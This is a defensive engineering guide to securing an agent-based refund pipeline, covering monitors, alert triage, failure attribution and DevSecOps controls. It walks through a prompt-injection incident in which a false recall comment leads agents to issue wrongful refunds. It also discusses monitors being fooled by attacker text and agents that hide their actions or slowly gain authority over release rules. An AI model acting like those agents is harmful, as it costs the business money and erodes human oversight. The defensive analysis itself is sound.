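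The fixed scenarios that the shop replays every night solve much of this problem because they hold the requests constant. If their results get worse too, the likely cause is a change by the supplier. If they stay steady while live refunds rise, the shop should first look at its customers, the live web and its own data. (During a rollout, the control group for the canary serves a similar purpose.)

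Steady scenario results don't fully rule out a fault in the model, because the scenarios may miss one that affects only some requests or servers. Mirto and colleagues also list memory among the causes of drift. The shop's scenarios start with an empty memory, so they can't detect bad notes that the live action agent has gradually collected. The shop should run a separate set of scenarios on a copy of the live memory.

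### Language models as monitors

A model can also monitor the pipeline by reading each trace and estimating the probability that something went wrong. Unlike a fixed rule, it can detect that the email promises a replacement while the trace shows a refund. But it can miss failures that look normal.

Naagarajan and Streif tested monitors on "silent failures", in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but reports no error. They used 660 runs, 64 of them successful, and measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. A judge based on a mid-sized Mistral model scored 0.43, no better than chance, while counting steps scored 0.72. They tested the judge with only one prompt, but they cite another study in which none of five judges with five prompts exceeded 0.65.

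The judge probably failed because success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful conversation could end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The shop's monitor should therefore check the refund table as well as the conversation.

A detector that compared the agent's activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) with those from successful runs scored 0.79. It scored only 0.62 on failures without any tool error. It also needs access to the model's internals, which the shop doesn't have for its hosted models.

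The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal for monitors. An attacker's text can also fool a monitor, as it can fool an AI code reviewer, so the monitor should not be able to approve actions or clear alerts from the fixed rules.

### Ten real alerts among 10,000 false ones

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

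real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,050 is real. Checking every alert for two minutes would take 333 hours a day, or more than 40 full-time reviewers. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only one real alert every two days.

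Monitoring fewer, riskier actions makes a much larger share of alerts real. If 15 of the shop's 3,000 monthly refunds are wrongful, the same monitor would produce about 14 real alerts and 30 false ones, so about a third would be real. The shop should therefore monitor refunds before it tries to cover every search and page view. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend using monitors to rank runs, so that people review the most suspicious ones first.

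### Triage in stages

Triage means deciding which alerts need attention. A check that takes little compute can close obvious false alarms, a model can investigate the rest, and people can decide any cases still unresolved.

Suppose each of two automated stages closes 95% of the false alerts it receives and wrongly closes 5% of the real ones. The 10,000 false alerts fall to 500 and then to 25, while the 9.5 real alerts fall to about 8.6. People now see about 34 alerts a day, of which one in four is real, but overall detection falls from 95% to 86%. The second stage will probably do worse than the first because the first will have removed the easy cases. The shop can measure how many real alerts are wrongly closed by having people check a random sample of closed alerts.

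The security team at Elastic, a software company, uses fixed database queries to close obvious false alarms and specialised agents to investigate the others, followed by a final review. Elastic, which uses its own product for this, says that an investigation that took a person 30 minutes now takes under three. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a similar arrangement in which findings pass to progressively more advanced models.

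Figma, which makes design software, described its security agents in 2026. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* explains that the agents investigate alerts, search past incidents, read audit logs and prepare code fixes. They have separate memories for past alerts, guidance on how to behave and the structure of the company's databases. Figma's engineers say that memory did most to make the system useful over time.

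Figma reports that its engineers resolve complex alerts about 70% faster and get 20% fewer urgent calls. The system reduced calls by lowering the severity of some alerts, which is an improvement only if those alerts really were less serious. InfoQ's account does not include a rate of missed incidents.

An investigating agent reads logs that may contain an attacker's text, so it needs the same limits as any other agent. Figma's agents create code changes only as drafts by default, which limits what a hijacked agent can do. Figma's protection against posting sensitive data in public Slack channels is weaker because it relies on prompts. If the shop built such an agent, it would also need to keep unreviewed conclusions out of the agent's memory, since one wrongly closed alert could lead it to close the next one too.

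### Containing an incident

Suppose the kettle maker's website lets visitors comment under its recall notices. Someone falsely comments that a recall also covers another kettle, the K200, and shares the trick on a forum. The shop's gateway checks whether the page is on the maker's site and names the product, and the comment meets both conditions. In one afternoon, the pipeline pays 31 refunds of $60 before an alert on refunds per product goes off.

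The engineer on duty first restricts the action agent by changing one line of the gateway's policy. Every refund for this maker's products then goes to a person, while customers can still ask questions and look up orders. If the engineer can't tell which agents are affected, stopping the whole pipeline is safer. Someone needs the authority to stop it at any hour without waiting for a meeting.

Next, the engineer revokes the credentials of the affected cases. They would expire within ten minutes, but more refunds could be issued in that time. The agents never see the payment password, so it probably doesn't need to be replaced. If the investigators can't rule out that it leaked, they should replace it and test that the payment service rejects the old one.

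The shop also has to preserve evidence before anyone cleans up. It suspends the jobs that delete sandboxes and old prompts, then copies the traces, agent memories, policy file and component manifest. It should save the recall page as the research agent received it, because the attacker may delete the comment. It should also record when it discovered the problem, since legal reporting deadlines may depend on that.

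Searching the traces for the page's hash then finds every case in which an agent read the comment, including cases where no customer has complained. The shop can cancel any pending refunds and decide what to do about the others.

### Finding the step that caused it

In the trace, record 9 contains the recall page with the false comment. The summary in record 12 attributes the comment's claim to the maker. Record 17 shows that the gateway allowed the refund because its code had "confirmed" the recall.

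Which step caused the failure depends on how "cause" is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. By that definition, the cause is the payment in record 17, because until then the action agent could still have asked for a photograph. But blaming the action agent wouldn't help the shop, which needs to fix how it confirms recalls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends looking for the first upstream failure that the trace supports. Here that is record 12, where the research agent presented a visitor's comment as the maker's statement.

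Reading traces takes a long time, so researchers have tested whether models can find the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, with failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Some of the methods it tested did worse than random guessing. Later methods did better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) got its best results by first filtering out irrelevant parts of the trace. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When in October 2026.

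| Best results | Traces | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, August 2026 | Two sets combined | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Short, 9 steps on average | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Long, 29 steps on average | 82.1% | 39.3% |

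The October figures combine the best scores of different models. Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, GPT-5.6 Terra at naming the step on short traces, and Opus 4.8 at naming the step on long traces. The percentages are consistent with only 28 long traces. If there were 28, then 39.3% is 11 correct answers, with a confidence interval of about 24% to 58%.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14% of short traces, while a simple classifier trained on its activations identified it in 48%. Such classifiers might lead to better tools, but they need labelled failures and access to the model's internals.

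A high score can also come from how people label the data. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. In most of the failures, the agent gave up, and the label marked the step where it did so, which is usually near the end. They could verify the decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did about as well as chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats such a rule. By that measure, several published methods still show a clear advantage on other data.

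Accuracy can be much lower on naturally occurring failures than on planted ones. The five models Zhu and Pu tested found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of 218 traces from three public agent systems. Some of the constructed traces fitted two different origins equally well, and the models had instructions to say when the evidence was insufficient. No model named a single origin when these traces contained little information, but two models did so every time when the traces were detailed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a team can have a complete trace and still explain the failure wrongly.

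The shop can therefore use a model to suggest which steps to examine first, but it should test the explanation by experiment. It can use its recording of the run to repeat the case from record 9 onwards, 20 times with the false comment and 20 times without it. If the pipeline issues a refund in 18 of the runs with the comment and in none of the runs without it, the comment very probably caused the refunds.

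### Repairing the pipeline and adding a test

Instructing the research agent to ignore comments would help, but a differently worded comment might still get through. Fixing the ordinary code that confirms recalls is more reliable. That code should read only the maker's official list of recalled products, and send the case to a person if it can't find one.

The shop turns the saved page into a unit test in which the recall check must return "not confirmed". It should also add the case to its whole-chain scenarios, with several rewordings of the comment, some hidden from the developers. The repaired version has a new release identifier, so it goes through the release gate and a canary like any other candidate. Refunds for this maker's products keep going to a person until the new version is fully in service.

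## Fitting the controls into an existing DevSecOps programme

The online shop already reviews code, scans libraries, tests its refund tool and keeps logs. A separate set of controls for the agent pipeline would repeat much of this work, so the shop should start from its existing controls and work out what each one lacks.

### Sixteen controls and their owners

In the table below, the platform team runs the build pipeline and the servers, and the customer-service manager decides what counts as a valid refund.

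| Conventional control | Counterpart for the agent pipeline | Change | Evidence it leaves | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency scanning | The same | Unchanged | Scan report | Platform team |
| Signed packages with provenance | The same | Unchanged | Signatures, attestations | Platform team |
| Secrets management | The same | Unchanged | Access log | Platform team |
| Unit tests | The same, for tools and the gateway | Unchanged | Test log | Developers |
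| Code review | Also covers prompts, tool descriptions and policies | Extended | Approved pull request | Developers |
| Bill of materials | Component manifest | Extended | Manifest, release identifier | Platform team |
| Integration tests | Repeated scenarios for the whole chain | Extended | Pass counts, traces | Developers |
| Penetration tests | Prompt injection by attackers who adapt | Extended | Attempts and successes | Security team |
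| Release approval | Gate that can pass, fail or hold | Extended | Log of every attempt | Release manager |
| Canary and rollback | Also covers memories and unfinished cases | Extended | Canary results, drill reports | Platform team |
| Access control | Tool gateway, one credential per case | Extended | Gateway decisions | Security team |
| Logs and alerts | Traces and drift detection | Extended | Traces, alerts | Platform team |
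| Incident response | Also replays cases and offsets agents' actions | Extended | Incident record, new scenario | Security team |
| None | Calibration of judge models | New | Human labels, error rates | Customer-service manager |
| None | Nightly replay to catch suppliers' changes | New | Nightly results | Platform team |
| None | Human approval of single tool calls | New | Approvals, catch rate on fake cases | Customer-service manager |

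The customer-service manager owns two of the new controls because engineers may not know whether a customer with a leaking kettle should get a refund. Each piece of evidence about a release, including the code review, should include the release's identifier, R.

An AI agent can do some of this work but shouldn't own any of the controls. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, distinguish repairing a build or rerunning a test from changing the rules of the build pipeline, such as its approval gates and rollback thresholds. None of the systems they examined lets an agent change those rules without human approval. They warn that an agent's authority can grow in small steps that each seem reasonable. An agent that writes patches might later get permission to edit workflow files, and then release thresholds.

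Barnes and colleagues relied partly on vendors' public documentation, which may be incomplete. They also found that the major platforms leave merging to people, but Claude Approvals can now approve some changes by itself.

### What NIST asks for

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) covers preparing the organisation, protecting software, producing it securely and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST expects each organisation to choose practices according to its risks and costs rather than treat the framework as a checklist.

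In April 2026, NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final, though NIST had planned to finish the next version by March 31. The draft of that version, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), adds practices for continuous improvement and for reliable updates. Under the practice on updates, producers should test them and preferably let customers control when they take effect. If the shop's model suppliers followed it, the shop could test a changed model before its own customers used it.

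The SSDF has a separate AI profile, SP 800-218A, titled *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It covers building models and integrating them into other software but excludes deployment and operation, so it is a poor guide to canaries or tool gateways. It also covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't address whether an honest customer gets the right refund.

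Several of its recommendations are still useful to the shop:

- Retest a model after retraining or when it gets new data sources.
- Log, monitor and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs.
- Set criteria for when to stop using a model or roll back to an earlier version.

The profile lists automated regression testing as something to consider rather than as a recommendation, although it is one of the most important controls for an agent pipeline. The advice to log everything conflicts with OpenTelemetry's default, which leaves prompts and outputs out of traces, but storing them separately satisfies both.

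Booth and colleagues suggest that companies agree in writing who is responsible for each practice and how they will show that they follow it. The shop can't scan or sign a hosted model's weights, so it needs this agreement with both of its suppliers.

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes lists of common security risks. OWASP (2025) released its list for agents on December 9, 2025, and it was still the current edition at the start of December 2026. At the shop, the ten risks might look like this:

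| Risk | Example at the shop | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A forum post persuades an agent to issue a refund | Tool gateway |
| Tool misuse | The action agent refunds the wrong order | Checks on arguments |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An agent uses another agent's credential | Separate, short-lived credentials |
| Supply chain | A search tool's description changes after approval | Pinned descriptions |
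| Unexpected code execution | The page reader runs code from a web page | Sandbox |
| Memory poisoning | An agent stores a false lesson about recalls | Memories labelled by release |
| Insecure messages between agents | Someone forges a research summary | Authenticated senders |
| Cascading failures | One false recall leads to many refunds | Circuit breaker |
| Exploiting human trust | A persuasive summary wins an approval | Original source on the approval screen |
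| Rogue agents | An agent hides what it did | Traces that agents can't edit |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a real incident or exploit for six of its ten risks, but none for insecure messages or cascading failures, the two risks most specific to chains of agents. So the list is better for finding missing controls than for estimating how often each failure happens.

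OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's mitigations include strict input validation, minimal permissions and human oversight.

### AWS's guidance, and the missing thresholds

AWS's guidance is the most detailed of the three. *Appendix A* lists the 150 practices in AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a guide to designing and running agents. AWS rates the risk of skipping a practice as high for 90 of them, medium for 59 and low for one, so the ratings give a small team little help in deciding where to start. The 30 security practices are a reasonable place to begin, although AWS also rates the risk of skipping 19 of those as high.

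AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that ordinary security practices still apply to every component, that fixed controls outside the model should limit what agents can do, and that agents should earn more autonomy through their record. For each type of action, the company using the agents compares what the agent recommended, what a person decided and what happened. If the record stays good, people can check that type of action afterwards instead of approving it in advance.

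AWS doesn't say how long the record has to be. Even a long record of agreement proves little if the approver clicks "approve" every time, so the shop has to check whether the refunds were valid.

NIST, OWASP and AWS agree on minimal permissions and on human involvement in consequential decisions. But neither NIST nor AWS specifies how well a release must perform. Booth and colleagues, writing for NIST, suggest considering human review above "risk-based thresholds" but give no values. AWS recommends explicit thresholds for task completion, false statements and tool choice, also without figures, and suggests setting them initially from the current version's results and tightening them later.

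General guidance can't set one threshold for both kettle refunds and medical advice, so two companies can follow the same guidance while one sets its release threshold at 80% and the other at 99%. AWS's starting point is reasonable for quality but risky for safety, because a shop whose current version leaks addresses in 4% of test runs would start by accepting those leaks.

AWS also sells the services its pipeline guidance recommends, including Amazon Bedrock Evaluations for tests, AgentCore for deployment and CloudWatch for alarms. The shop can use other products for all of these. Independent experiments also support the advice to put fixed controls outside the model, so AWS's commercial interest isn't a strong reason to doubt it. AWS's suggestion that specialised agents might one day replace some of those controls has much less support, because an attacker may be able to manipulate the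 controlling agent too.

### One process or a separate AI security team

AWS argues that companies should extend their existing security frameworks to cover agents instead of replacing them. The alternative is a separate AI security team with its own tools.

A separate team can specialise in work that few application security engineers have done, such as calibrating a judge model or writing attacks that adapt to a defence. The team is also independent of developers who want to meet a release date. The SSDF partly supports that independence, since it calls for a design review by someone who wasn't involved in the design.

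The main problem is that attacks cross the boundary between the teams. At Cline, a possible attack route ran from a triage agent through a shared cache to a release job and its publishing token. An AI team might have checked the agent's prompt and a platform team the release job, but it could easily be that neither was responsible for the cache. Separate toolchains can also produce separate release decisions about the same product, perhaps based on different versions.

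One build pipeline and release gate, with specialists writing the tests, therefore seems better than two parallel processes. A company with many agent products can employ a central group of specialists. The shop could train one engineer and hire an outside tester before it adds a tool or changes a model. AWS bases its case for extending existing practice on its own experience and does not compare the two arrangements, so there is little evidence for either.

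### A test budget

Suppose one run of the pipeline costs $0.50. The shop has 50 scenarios and could divide its tests like this:

| When | What to run | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit | Unit tests and recorded incidents that need no model | None | Almost nothing |
| Commits that can change an agent's behaviour | 10 scenarios, 20 runs each | 200 | $100 |
| Every night | 50 scenarios, 5 runs each, on the version in service and the latest merged version | 500 | $250 |
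| Before release | 50 scenarios, 100 runs each | 5,000 | $2,500 |

Running the baseline alongside the candidate before release doubles that cost to $5,000, but the total depends heavily on the price per run. At Im's actual cost of 4 cents per conversation, 5,000 runs would cost $200, while at Bhardwaj's upper estimate of $15 they would cost $75,000.

The commit check finds large failures quickly but misses many smaller ones. Suppose the shop knows from earlier runs that each scenario normally succeeds 90% of the time. The commit check raises an alarm if any scenario fails at least 7 of its 20 runs, and the release test raises one if any scenario fails at least 21 of its 100 runs. With these limits, an unchanged version sets off a false alarm in about 2% of commit checks and 4% of release tests.

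| One scenario's success rate falls from 90% to | Chance that the commit check detects it | Chance that the release test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% | 98% |
| 50% | 94% | Almost 100% |

The commit check also skips 40 of the 50 scenarios. If a change reduces the success rate of one random scenario to 50%, the check has only a 19% chance of detecting it (10/50 × 94%). Choosing the ten scenarios based on which component changed should improve this. Rare failures mostly get through as well. A wrongful refund that happens once in 1,000 runs has an 18% chance of appearing in 200 runs.

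The check is better at finding broad declines. If the pass rate falls to 80% in all ten scenarios, an alarm set at 28 failures in the 200 runs would almost always detect the decline. If it falls to 85%, the alarm would detect it about two times in three.

These tests can cost more than running the product. Suppose developers make ten commits on each of 22 working days, and three of each day's commits can change an agent's behaviour. The commit checks cost $6,600 a month, the nightly runs $7,500 and two releases with baselines $10,000, which comes to $24,100. By comparison, serving the shop's 10,000 monthly requests costs $5,000 at the same price per run, and fifteen wrongful refunds of $60 cost $900.

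A shop of this size could run the commit check once a day on all merged changes, limit nightly tests to the version in service, and release once a month. That would still cost about $11,000. A lower limit on automatic refunds may protect the shop better than more test runs. A larger company can spread the same test costs over many more requests.

### Waivers that expire

Sometimes a team has a good reason to release a version that misses a requirement, such as when a supplier retires a model before its replacement has passed every test. The SSDF asks teams to justify relaxing or waiving any security requirement, but a waiver without an expiry date can easily become permanent.

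Take the earlier example of a version that the release gate holds because 6 wrongful refunds in 200 attacks can't rule out a rate above 5%. The waiver might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | 26c9 only |
| Requirement | Under 5% of attacks lead to a wrongful refund |
| Reason | The supplier retires the old model on Friday |
| Temporary protection | A person approves every refund that depends on a web page |
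| Person responsible for the fix | Lead developer |
| Approved by | Security manager |
| Expires | After 14 days |

The waiver covers only the release it names. The shop can keep it in the repository, where the release gate and the tool gateway can read its expiry date. When the waiver expires, the gateway should send every refund to a person until the shop fixes the problem or someone approves a new waiver. An email alone is easy to ignore. If the team has renewed a waiver twice, either the limit is wrong or nobody is working on the fix.

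Some requirements, such as the refund tool's cap, should have no waivers.

### Emergency releases

In an emergency, the shop should first restrict the affected tool or return to a version that has already passed the gate, since neither requires new code. If it needs a new version, it can run a shorter set of tests before release: all the unit tests, a test that reproduces the incident that caused the emergency, the fixed list of attacks and the $100 commit check. It should then run the full tests within a day, and roll back or restrict the release if they fail.

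The shop should keep the second reviewer even in an emergency, because attackers exploit urgency. The group that hijacked Trivy, for example, labelled malicious code as a security fix.

Many companies also have a "break-glass" account for when the normal controls are unavailable. AWS's *Implement break-glass procedures* says such an account can bypass established controls, and recommends protecting it with measures such as a hardware security key. At the shop, no agent should be able to use the account. Any use should alert the security team, and access should end after an hour. The next day, someone other than the person who used it should review what they did.

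The shop also needs a way to work without its agents. AWS's *Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written manual procedures that staff rehearse before an emergency. For example, the shop's employees could handle refunds without the pipeline for one afternoon every few months. This would show whether they still have the access and knowledge to do it.

### Legal duties

Most of the EU AI Act's logging and incident-reporting duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company that uses such a system must monitor it, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The provider normally has at most 15 days to report such an incident.

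The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company with a high-risk system should confirm the date in the Act's consolidated text before relying on the delay.

Ordinary kettle refunds aren't a high-risk use. But since August 2, 2026, a shop that builds its own support system for EU customers has had to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If an agent leaks customers' addresses, the EU's data-protection law also applies. It generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

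California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, apply to developers of frontier models. They place no duties on organisations that only buy access to these models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under SB 53 and within 72 hours under the RAISE Act. These reports go to state authorities, so an organisation's contracts should require its suppliers to tell it directly about faults that affect its agents.

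### Gaps in the research

*LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 2024 to mid-2026. Most use language models for security work, such as finding vulnerabilities or reading logs, rather than testing how to secure a product built from models. One exception looks for vulnerabilities in agents.

Five studies are mainly about testing, four each about coding and monitoring, three each about planning and review, and two about deployment. With so few studies, the differences between stages may partly reflect the search terms. The more informative finding is that the studies largely omit software supply chains, secrets management and the code that configures servers, even though the attacks on TanStack, LiteLLM and Cline in 2026 all involved supply chains or stolen credentials.

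Chitraju and Pritom also found that most studies used benchmarks, open-source projects or controlled settings. One of the few large industrial tests was of LogSage, a system that diagnoses failed builds. At ByteDance, it processed about 1.07 million build-pipeline executions, and more than 98% of the root causes it identified were correct. This figure is its precision, which doesn't measure how many failures it left undiagnosed.
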